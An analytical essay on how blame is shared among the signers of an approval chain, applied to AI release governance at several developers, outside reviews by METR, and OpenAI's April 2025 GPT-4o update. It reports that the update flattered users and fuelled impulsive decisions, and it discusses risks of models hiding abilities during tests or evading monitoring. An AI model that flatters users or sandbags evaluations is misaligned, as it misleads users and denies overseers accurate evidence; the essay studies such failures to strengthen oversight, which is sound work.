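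Requiring every signature is much worse when they are needed to stop harm. Jiang and Naumov discuss American states where a clemency board and the governor must both support a prisoner's petition. If both refuse and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent, neither is responsible in their sense, because neither could have guaranteed clemency. A company that requires three signatures to recall a dangerous product creates the same problem.

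In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) offer a way to assign responsibility in such a case. Suppose the engineer signs the recall, but the reviewer refuses before the executive gets to choose. The reviewer could not have guaranteed a recall, but by signing he could have guaranteed that the executive would be responsible if the recall failed. He is therefore responsible for the gap in responsibility, and they call this second-order responsibility. If the engineer refuses first, her responsibility is third-order. They prove that when *n* people each act once in turn, somebody is always responsible at the *n*th order or below.

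It is unclear how much blame people deserve for third-order responsibility. A simpler solution is to let any one of the three signers order a recall, because each could then guarantee that it happens.

### When a signer may rely on someone else's check

Naumov and Tao argue that someone drawing straws is not responsible for picking the wrong one, because she did not know which to pick. When every signer in a chain must approve, a signer cannot claim that kind of ignorance, because she knows that refusing will stop the release. But she may not know of any reason to refuse, and she will often say in her defence that she relied on a colleague.

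*Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* gives the plausible starting point that a person is not to blame for a bad outcome if she did not know and could not have known that her action would cause it. Taken literally, this would excuse almost no signer, since an executive could have hired experts to repeat every test. Thompson's rule that negligent ignorance is no excuse is more practical. Whether ignorance is negligent depends partly on how much the outcome matters to society and on whether blaming people will deter others. For example, a signer may reasonably trust a colleague's word about a change to a button's colour, but it may be negligent to do so for a change to an emergency brake.

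An investigator can start by asking whose job the check was. If it was the signer's own, she can't excuse herself by saying she assumed someone else would do it. If it was a colleague's, the investigator should ask what evidence the signer had that he had done it. A list of completed tests is much better evidence than a signature. A very short review or a history of skipped tests should have made her suspicious.

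An executive's blame also depends on how hard it would have been to check the reviewer's work. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the reviewer skipped a test, and a 1% chance that a skipped test hides a defect that would cause £20 million of harm. The expected harm from trusting him is £4,000. Asking him for the results takes a few minutes, so an executive who doesn't ask is hard to excuse. Repeating the test might cost £50,000, and she could reasonably decide against it if she had no particular reason to doubt him. The calculation leaves out any duty she has to check regardless of cost, and people rarely know these probabilities well.

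Reliance is hardest to judge when it is mutual. If the engineer's manual assigns the cold-weather test to the reviewer, and the reviewer's manual assigns it to the engineer, each has good reason to believe, wrongly, that the other runs it. Braham and van Hees call the result an *epistemic void*, in which nobody is responsible because everyone's mistake was justified. They once argued that this could happen only in rather peculiar circumstances, but they now say that the argument is not very convincing outside committee voting.

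Mutual reliance may be fairly common in approval chains, but it is often unjustified. At the Hyatt Regency, Duncan and the steel fabricator each thought the other had designed the connection, and either could have discovered the mistake by asking the other. The signers in the case of the two manuals have a better excuse, unless they had noticed that they never received the results. The person who wrote the manuals, or approved them without comparing them, bears more responsibility.

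Sometimes only one signer was at fault. The article *Being implicated* describes a large group who pour a solvent into a lake because a normally reliable source told them it was harmless. Adam does the same, knowing that it is toxic. The others pour in enough to kill the lake's fish many times over, and Adam's small amount would have been harmless on its own. The article suggests that it is fitting to resent Adam's recklessness but not to blame him for the dead fish.

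A signer who knew about the defect might hope to use Adam's excuse that refusing would have made no difference. The excuse might work under majority rule if two deceived colleagues had already cast enough votes for approval, but it fails when everyone must approve, because her refusal would have prevented the harm.

### Decisions that no signer supported

Some procedures can approve a release that every signer opposes. Suppose the company asks signers three questions instead of asking for a verdict on the release, and goes ahead if each question gets a majority of yes answers.

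| | Did the tests pass? | Is the hazard list complete? | Does the backup work? | Should we release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Executive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Philip Pettit argues that it can create a responsibility void, because everyone answered honestly and nobody supported the result. Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted strategically by answering no to every question. They consider this a reasonable alternative, so they see a void only if morality forbids such a vote.

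Their reply may work for a hiring committee, but it is less convincing for a safety record. A reviewer who writes that the tests failed when they passed has falsified evidence that other people may need. A better procedure would let each signer answer the questions honestly and then separately approve or refuse the release. If every signer must approve, the release in the table stops at once.

Hein Duijf and Frederik van De Putte accept that strategic voting removes the responsibility void here, but show that it does not always do so. In their example, three experts advise on a farm policy that would produce a surplus of food. Leaving aside a question about inequality, the government should adopt the policy if the experts find both a surplus and a need for one, or neither. All three report a surplus but no need for one, so the policy is rejected. An expert who wanted to save it could not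 have known which answer to change. Saying "no surplus" would help if the others saw no need for one, but hurt if they did. Each expert has therefore done as much as anyone could to prevent the rejection, and nobody is responsible for it.

They also prove that this cannot happen if each answer always pushes the decision in the same direction, regardless of the other answers. A designer using a scoring form can meet this condition by wording the questions so that a yes never counts against a release. The proofs exclude rules that require unanimity on a question, so they do not directly cover a form that needs three yeses to each question.

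Even without a void, people may be responsible for different parts of the same result, which Braham and van Hees call *fragmentation*. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice are theorists, and Ben and Charlie are men. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The reverse is true of Charlie's supporter, and the chair is responsible for both.

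Braham and van Hees prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, a procedure can always avoid both voids and fragmentation only if one person can impose any outcome. The theorem therefore applies to a choice between full release, a limited trial and cancellation, but not to a plain choice between approving and refusing. Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation, because a void lets culpable managers escape blame. The disadvantage of fragmentation is that an investigator must weigh different contributions against each other, and the people involved can contest every comparison.

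### Blaming the company itself

Pettit and Christian List instead conclude from such cases that a company can be an agent in its own right and a fit target for blame. They argue that a company can have settled procedures for forming judgments and acting on them, and that those judgments can differ from the views of every member. Pettit adds a practical reason for blaming companies, since people could otherwise organise themselves so that they caused harm together and nobody had to answer for it.

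Critics reply that a company acts only through its members. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued that moral responsibility belongs to the people who bring about an act, and worried that blaming the corporation would let them escape. Thompson thinks the dispute matters little in practice. A government can fine or condemn a company whether or not the company is a moral agent, and individuals will bear the consequences either way. He objects only to holding the organisation alone responsible.

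His position seems the most useful for an investigator. The company usually has more money than any signer to compensate victims, and more power to change its procedures. But a fine paid by shareholders does not establish whether the reviewer ignored a warning. If the three signers had good excuses, the company may still owe compensation, and the investigator should not blame one of them just to have someone to name.

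### Whether sharing blame makes it smaller

Compensation has to add up to a fixed total. If the victims lost £9 million, each of the three signers might owe £3 million, or the most careless might owe more. Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish blameworthiness from liability, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. There is no obvious reason why blame should have a fixed total, so it doesn't follow that each signer deserves a third of it.

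Suppose the engineer is the only signer and carelessly approves a defective product. Now suppose two other people also had to approve it and were just as careless. She did the same thing in both cases, and her refusal would still have stopped the release, so it would be strange if her colleagues' carelessness made her less to blame. This supports Zimmerman's view that responsibility does not shrink as the group grows. The total blame is higher with three careless signers, but that is reasonable because three people did something wrong instead of one.

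A tenth signer who skims one page is often less to blame than a sole signer who skims the whole file, because the company asked less of her. If it had asked all ten to read the whole file, having nine colleagues would be a poor excuse. Signers can therefore deserve different amounts of blame without splitting a fixed total between them.

A signer can be held fully responsible for her own failure without being blamed for everything that followed. Thompson notes that even after an investigator has blamed every individual as far as possible, the harm often seems far greater than their combined faults. For example, hundreds of people may have died because of a few skipped tests and hurried signatures.

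### Making someone responsible for the chain

Thompson responds to this remainder by looking at who designed the organisation and who failed to fix it. The person who wrote the conflicting manuals never signed the release, but may have done more to cause the accident than anyone who signed it. This approach has limits because procedures often grow over many years, some of the people who shaped them have left, and those who noticed a fault may have had no power to correct it.

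Thompson proposes appointing specific people to monitor the organisation's structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this and the same weakness causes another disaster, everyone will know whom to blame. These overseers must be independent enough to criticise the organisation and know it well enough to understand its faults. The two requirements conflict because much of the best information comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson admits that the proposal also adds more hands, though with more precisely defined duties.

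Investigators have to identify individual errors before anyone can redesign the structure. Thompson criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for deliberately avoiding individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart." The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared," but did not make clear who should have shared it, so a reformer could not tell which jobs needed to change. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had more independent experts and traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes, although it also tried not to assign specific blame.

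Finding out who did what need not lead to punishment, and Thompson wants the information even when no one will be disciplined. This responds to an objection some safety specialists would raise, that people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. After the accident with the conflicting manuals, the investigator would record that the engineer and the reviewer each skipped the cold-weather test, and why. The company could then assign the test to one of them and appoint someone outside the chain to compare the manuals whenever either changes.

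## Tracing who approves an AI model's release

If a newly released AI model helped criminals shut down a power grid, investigators would want to know who had approved the release and who could have refused. They could start with the developer's *safety framework*, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to train or release a model. Companies write these frameworks themselves and revise them often, so the investigators would need the version in force when the company decided to release the model.

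Some people at AI companies can halt a release but are not signers, because the release doesn't require their approval. If they do nothing, it goes ahead.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives an advisory role to the staff experts who assess the risks of the company's models and draft a *Risk Report*. The other employees who look for weak methods and missing evidence are also advisers, as are the trusted outsiders whom Anthropic usually asks for comments.

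The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans to develop or release models can proceed. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them, but the natural reading is that both must approve, which makes both signers. The policy also has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the RSO, so it does not establish how secure an RSO's refusal would be.

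The report has to explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, and why. That is a much broader judgment than a Qualified Person makes when certifying that a batch of medicine meets its specification. The approvers do not certify that a model falls below some fixed level of danger.

After approving the report, the chief executive and the RSO send it, with their decisions and the internal comments, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Ordinarily, the policy requires only that the board and the Trust be told. The board could presumably still overrule or replace the chief executive, as company boards generally can, but the release procedure doesn't include that step.

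The board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report, along with the chief executive and the RSO, when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might find that a model would make large cyberattacks easier, but argue that releasing it adds little danger because a rival's model already makes them just as easy. Anthropic calls this *marginal risk analysis*. The policy does not assign anyone to decide whether the comparison plays a "major" role, so the chief executive and the RSO may be the ones who decide whether they need anyone else's approval.

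This exception matters more than it would have under the previous policy, which committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. For example, if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate its research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise restricts what the signers may approve without adding another signer.

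### Approving a report and approving a release

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every release. Each report covers the models public on a chosen date and some models used only inside the company. The chosen date can be up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date might not appear in a full Risk Report for about six months.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets out the steps of drafting, criticism and joint approval for Risk Reports, but does not expressly extend them to these separate analyses.

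The RSO's listed duties include approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, so an investigator tracing a particular model's approval should look first for a decision by the RSO. The chief executive may well approve every major launch, but the policy requires this approval only as part of the Risk Report procedure.

In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must also review certain decisions to use a new model inside the company, though the model is already in use by then. It must explain how it made each decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable.

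### When outsiders review Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if two conditions hold together:

- *The report covers a "highly capable" model.* This means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
- *The public version is "significantly redacted".* This means that Anthropic has removed so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets this description.

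Outside review is not compulsory if only one condition holds, so it isn't required for a heavily redacted report on less capable models or a nearly complete report on highly capable ones. However, the Trust can ask for a review of all or part of any Risk Report. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 gave the Trust that power, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers.

The reviewers see the report too late to affect the original approval. If the chief executive and the RSO approve a report and send it to the board and the Trust on 1 March, Anthropic has until 8 March to give it to the reviewers. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments could arrive on 7 April, more than five weeks after the approval. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. Even then,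 the chief executive and the RSO could approve the report before the reviewers see it.

Outside reviewers may publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, but they cannot stop a release. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and their organisation should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Between them, they must see every section of the report with almost nothing removed.

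About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, including whether the right people approved a report. The check does not assess whether their decision was sound.

At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. They have no vote, but any employee can report a possible breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member.

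### OpenAI's single decider

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before a release, staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

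Staff then describe the safeguards in a second report. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.

The group's role is therefore advisory. The framework allows the chief executive to decide without it and rules out a "filibuster", so the group cannot block a release by withholding its recommendation. The chief executive or a designee also appoints its members to one-year terms and chooses its chair.

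But the group does have the final say on some earlier questions, such as whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. An investigator should therefore check whether a model went through the full procedure, as well as who approved it at the end.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI does not require its board's approval for this, whereas Anthropic requires more people to approve decisions that rely on comparisons with competitors.

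### The committee that can halt an OpenAI release

Under the Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the chief executive to wait for either body before a release.

The committee's position looks stronger in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured in October 2025. The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which kept control of a new for-profit company. The memorandum confirms that the committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models," even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

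The agreement also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security, but does not define the phrase. It could mean that the company needs the committee's consent before every major release, which would make the committee a signer, or only that the company cannot go ahead if the committee objects. The second meaning better fits an earlier account by OpenAI, in which company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases and the committee has authority to delay a release until its concerns are addressed. Fortune (2025) likewise describes a four-person panel that can halt releases it finds unsafe.

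The published evidence shows that the committee can block a release, but it is unclear whether every release needs its approval. Anyone designing an approval chain should settle this in writing, because it determines whether a release waits or goes ahead when the committee is too busy to review it.

On safety and security matters, the committee's members and the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. The rule does not mention an executive who makes the release decision under the Preparedness Framework.

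Under the agreement, OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the authority of the committee that can halt a release, and at least 21 days' notice of certain corporate changes, such as a change of control. The attorney general does not approve releases and is not necessarily told about them.

These arrangements may soon change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) judged a model's safeguards sufficient for release.

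### Outside testers and pauses in training at OpenAI

Outsiders can take part in OpenAI's process before a release decision, but the company usually chooses whether they do. The Safety Advisory Group "may" ask independent experts for an opinion. OpenAI has outside organisations test a model's capabilities or safeguards if it thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Because their job is to assess, they are advisers if they report before a release decision and reviewers if they report after it.

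OpenAI also expects some employees to stop dangerous activity during training. According to the company, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A pause is therefore the default when they are uncertain, whereas a release goes ahead unless the committee or the board steps in. The rule covers activity during training and testing, and does not let these teams veto a release.

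### Whether OpenAI names anyone

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The framework does not say whether they could hold back a European release that the chief executive had approved, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of release decisions.

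The two frameworks also define serious harm differently. The Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A risk could therefore matter to the companies responsible for legal compliance but be too small to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

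Neither framework names an individual who answers for a release. The Preparedness Framework identifies an office, the chief executive, who can delegate the decision, and it does not require the delegate's name to be published. Anthropic's policy also refers to its chief executive and RSO by office. The California agreement names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as chair of the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can stop a release, but leading it does not make him the person who answers for approving one.

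### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. In the February 2025 version, a model that reaches such a level needs a *safety case*, an argument that the protections have made the risk acceptable. An "appropriate" corporate governance body is a signer, because the company makes the model generally available only after that body has found the argument adequate.

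The framework is less definite about which body that is. It gives three internal councils as examples of who might approve the company's response when a model approaches a critical level. An investigator would need internal records to learn which council considered a given model and who sat on it. The September 2025 version extended safety case reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company.

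Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, describes a process closer to OpenAI's. Staff assess a model's capabilities and protections, then recommend whether to deploy it. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. The framework identifies these officers by role but not by name, and an outsider cannot tell from it whether an executive or a delegate made a particular decision.

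### What the EU requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the most detailed public rules on dividing responsibility within an AI developer. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but it gives those that do a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to assign four jobs:

- *Oversight* of how the company manages severe risks, which can go to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
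- *Ownership* of those risks, which can go to senior executives, who may pass parts of the job to people such as the head of research.
- *Support and monitoring*, which can go to an executive who does not also run the core business that creates the risks.
- *Assurance* that the other arrangements work, which can go to a chief internal auditor, with help from outside if appropriate.

The Code therefore spreads responsibility across several roles instead of making one person answer for each release. It does not require companies to publish the names of the people in these roles. OpenAI describes its governance framework as a public summary of a fuller one it maintains for the EU, which may be more specific about who does what.

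A company that signs the Code also promises not to go ahead with a model unless it finds the risks acceptable. It must normally send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office does not have to approve that report before the release. If serious problems emerge, the European Commission can require a developer under the AI Act to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer for not complying. The Commission would probably use this power only after a release.

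### American laws and access before release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but developers do not need its permission to release a model. The law does not require them to name an accountable individual.

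New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, and does not require developers to get the state's approval before a release. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

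Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors may later find that a company broke its own rules in approving a model, but the company does not need their approval to release it.

The federal government's role is harder to classify. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so formally the government is an informed party, or an adviser if officials comment on what they find. But Lawfare's analysis (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used separate export-control powers that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A company can refuse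 access without violating the order, but the government may have other legal means of stopping the release.

Of these public bodies, only the European Commission and the federal government have a clear power to take a model off the market, but companies can release a model without approval from either. The required approvals all come from inside the companies, unless one counts Anthropic's Trust as an outsider. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

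### The roles side by side

The table summarizes each developer's published rules. "Can block" includes parties that can halt or reverse a release even if their approval isn't required beforehand.

| Developer | Final decider | Others who can block | Those who only advise or are told | Named accountable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026 policy) | Chief executive and RSO | Board and Trust, if a comparison with competitors plays a major role | Staff experts and outside commenters advise. The board and Trust are otherwise told. Outside reviewers comment afterwards. | None, only the two offices |
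| OpenAI (April 2025 framework and October 2025 agreement) | Chief executive or a designee | Safety and Security Committee, and the board | Safety Advisory Group and outside testers advise | None for the release decision. Kolter is named as committee chair. |
| Google DeepMind (2025 frameworks) | An "appropriate" governance body, if the model has reached a critical level | None specified | Staff who prepare the safety case | None |
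| Microsoft (February 2025 framework) | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | None specified | Staff who assess the model and recommend a decision | None, only the executives' role |

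## Judging whether the parties to an AI release rely on one another

A list of who can refuse a release doesn't show how carefully each of them examined it, or whether some checked less because others were involved. The evidence on that is mostly indirect. It consists of companies' descriptions of incidents, outside evaluators' published reviews, and inference from nurses, inspectors and auditors, who do rather different work. None of it measures how well the people who reviewed a particular AI model would have done on their own.

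Some parties rely on the others because nobody gave them the evidence. Some have the evidence but don't read it, because they trust whoever looked before them or will look next. Social loafing can explain only the second case, but in both cases fewer parties check the release than approve it.

### Counting the checks behind each claim

A board member reviewing a release beforehand, or an investigator afterwards, can find out how many checks it had by going through the safety argument one claim at a time.

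1. Write down the main safety claims that the release depends on. Each should be narrow enough for a test to prove it wrong. "The model is safe" is too broad, but "the filters block 95% of requests for help with attacking a power grid" can fail a test.
2. Mark what each party did about each claim. It may have *produced* the evidence, *re-run* the test or devised its own, *read* the evidence, or only been *told* the conclusion.
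3. Note which version of the evidence each party saw, and whether it saw it before the decision.
4. Count one check for the party that produced the evidence and one for each party that re-ran it.

Here is how the marks might look for an imaginary release:

| Claim | Safety staff | Outside testers | Advisory group | Chief executive | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filters block requests for help with attacking a power grid | Produced | Re-ran, with their own attacks | Read | Told | 2 |
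| Outsiders cannot steal the model | Produced | Told | Read | Told | 1 |
| The model does not hide its abilities during tests | Produced | Read | Read | Told | 1 |

If all four parties approve all three claims, the file contains 12 approvals, but only four come from someone who tested anything. A claim that only one party tested has been checked once, however many people approved it.

A careful reader can still notice that a conclusion goes beyond the data or that nobody ran an obvious test, but she has to take the data on trust. Repeating a test can expose a mistake in the original run. But if the test measures the wrong thing, repeating it will give the same wrong answer, and only a different test is likely to help.

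The first step may be the hardest. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are currently too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than check the companies' claims one by one. That fits the procedure well enough, since an investigator adds a check by gathering new evidence about a claim, but not by confirming that the company's argument is coherent.

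### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several dangers, including *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Eight numbered claims support the rating. The right-hand column suggests what someone outside the company would have to do to add a check.

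| Anthropic's claims | What a further check might involve |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Testing separately whether they can do harmful work unnoticed |
| 2–4. Known misalignment would do little expected harm. Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely if it affects everything a model does, and would do little expected harm if it appears only in some situations | Running new tests of the models' behaviour and inspecting how Anthropic trained them |
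| 5–6. Safeguards would be likely, or somewhat likely, to prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned | Staging harmful actions and counting how many the monitoring catches |
| 7. Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong | Drawing up a separate list before reading Anthropic's |
| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Trying to slip such a change past the company's controls |

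METR did none of these things for its October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* they describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR's mark is therefore "read" for all eight claims.

Many other people could read the report, including the executives who approved it, the board, the Trust and hundreds of employees. The report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. No matter how many of these readers were satisfied with the report, that did not mean any more tests had been run.

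METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk from its models as of July 2026 as low. But METR relied mainly on one part of Anthropic's argument, the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

A made-up calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: a model capable of causing one (a 2% chance), misalignment in such a model (10%), and then a failure of the safeguards (20%). A reader who trusts all three figures puts the risk at 0.04%. A reader who trusts only the capability figure cannot rule out a risk of up to 2%, which is 50 times higher. Both might call the risk low, but the second reader has no other estimate to rely on once the company builds a more capable model.

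METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would probably lead to it even when the risk was considerable, however many people approve it.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the safeguards, which is why the procedure records who saw which version.

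The terms of the review also left METR in a weak position. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and made a methodological improvement, but did not change its conclusions. The formal outside reviewers under Anthropic's policy have more freedom to publish. A veto can distort the record even if the company never mentions it, because the public sees only the reviews the company let through. This review was critical enough to suggest that Anthropic did not use its veto to distort the record here.

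The review came out on 20 October, more than nine weeks after the report, so it could not have informed the decision to approve the report, though the people approving it might have expected some kind of review. METR relied on Anthropic's evidence because it had no other, and it told readers so clearly. This is a shortage of checks, but it does not look like loafing.

### What METR did with more access

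METR's assessments have varied considerably from one review to the next. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal materials, answered written questions and let METR interview its staff. A reviewer who can ask questions may catch much that they would miss by reading the document alone.

When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it could also draw on its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete. METR had not collected these for the review, but they were separate evidence about the model's capabilities. For other parts of the argument, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR a draft by its internal reviewers. Seeing that draft made METR's review a primed check. The draft may well have helped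 METR find weak points faster, but it may also have steered METR towards those that Anthropic's staff had already noticed.

METR disagreed with Anthropic in two reviews of a different danger, that AI will automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR released an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

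By November, METR had much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This doesn't show that more access leads to more disagreement, because METR had already disagreed in May, and its October review was critical even though it had few resources.

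METR's better access did not extend to everyone who relies on its work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR shared its main conclusions freely and described what was missing, but warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different evaluator might have read it differently. A government official who relies on the published assessment is therefore close to the "told" end of the scale, however thorough METR was. If the official then approves something based on the assessment, three organisations will be behind the decision, but they may all be relying on the same set of measurements.

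### Why OpenAI released a model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release.

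| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The update is capable and generally useful | Standard sets of test questions | Generally good |
| Users will like it | A trial with a small number of users | Good |
| It won't help malicious users do direct harm | Safety tests that could block a launch | Apparently passed, since the user trial normally comes after them |
| It won't flatter users or tell them whatever they want to hear | No dedicated test. Experts tried the model by hand | Some said it felt slightly off |

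So the update went through four kinds of check, but only an informal one covered the claim that turned out to be false. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o before, and some of its researchers worked on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the launch process. The expert testers did not specifically report flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

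Two of the checks that went well were also less informative than they seemed. While training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it judges its user trials partly by the same kind of feedback. A model that learned to win approval through flattery would tend to do well in the trial, so the trial was a poor way to detect the fault. Several changes to the model had also looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI now thinks they may have caused the flattery in combination. Similarly, three signers can each approve their own part of a file without anyone noticing that the parts don't fit together.

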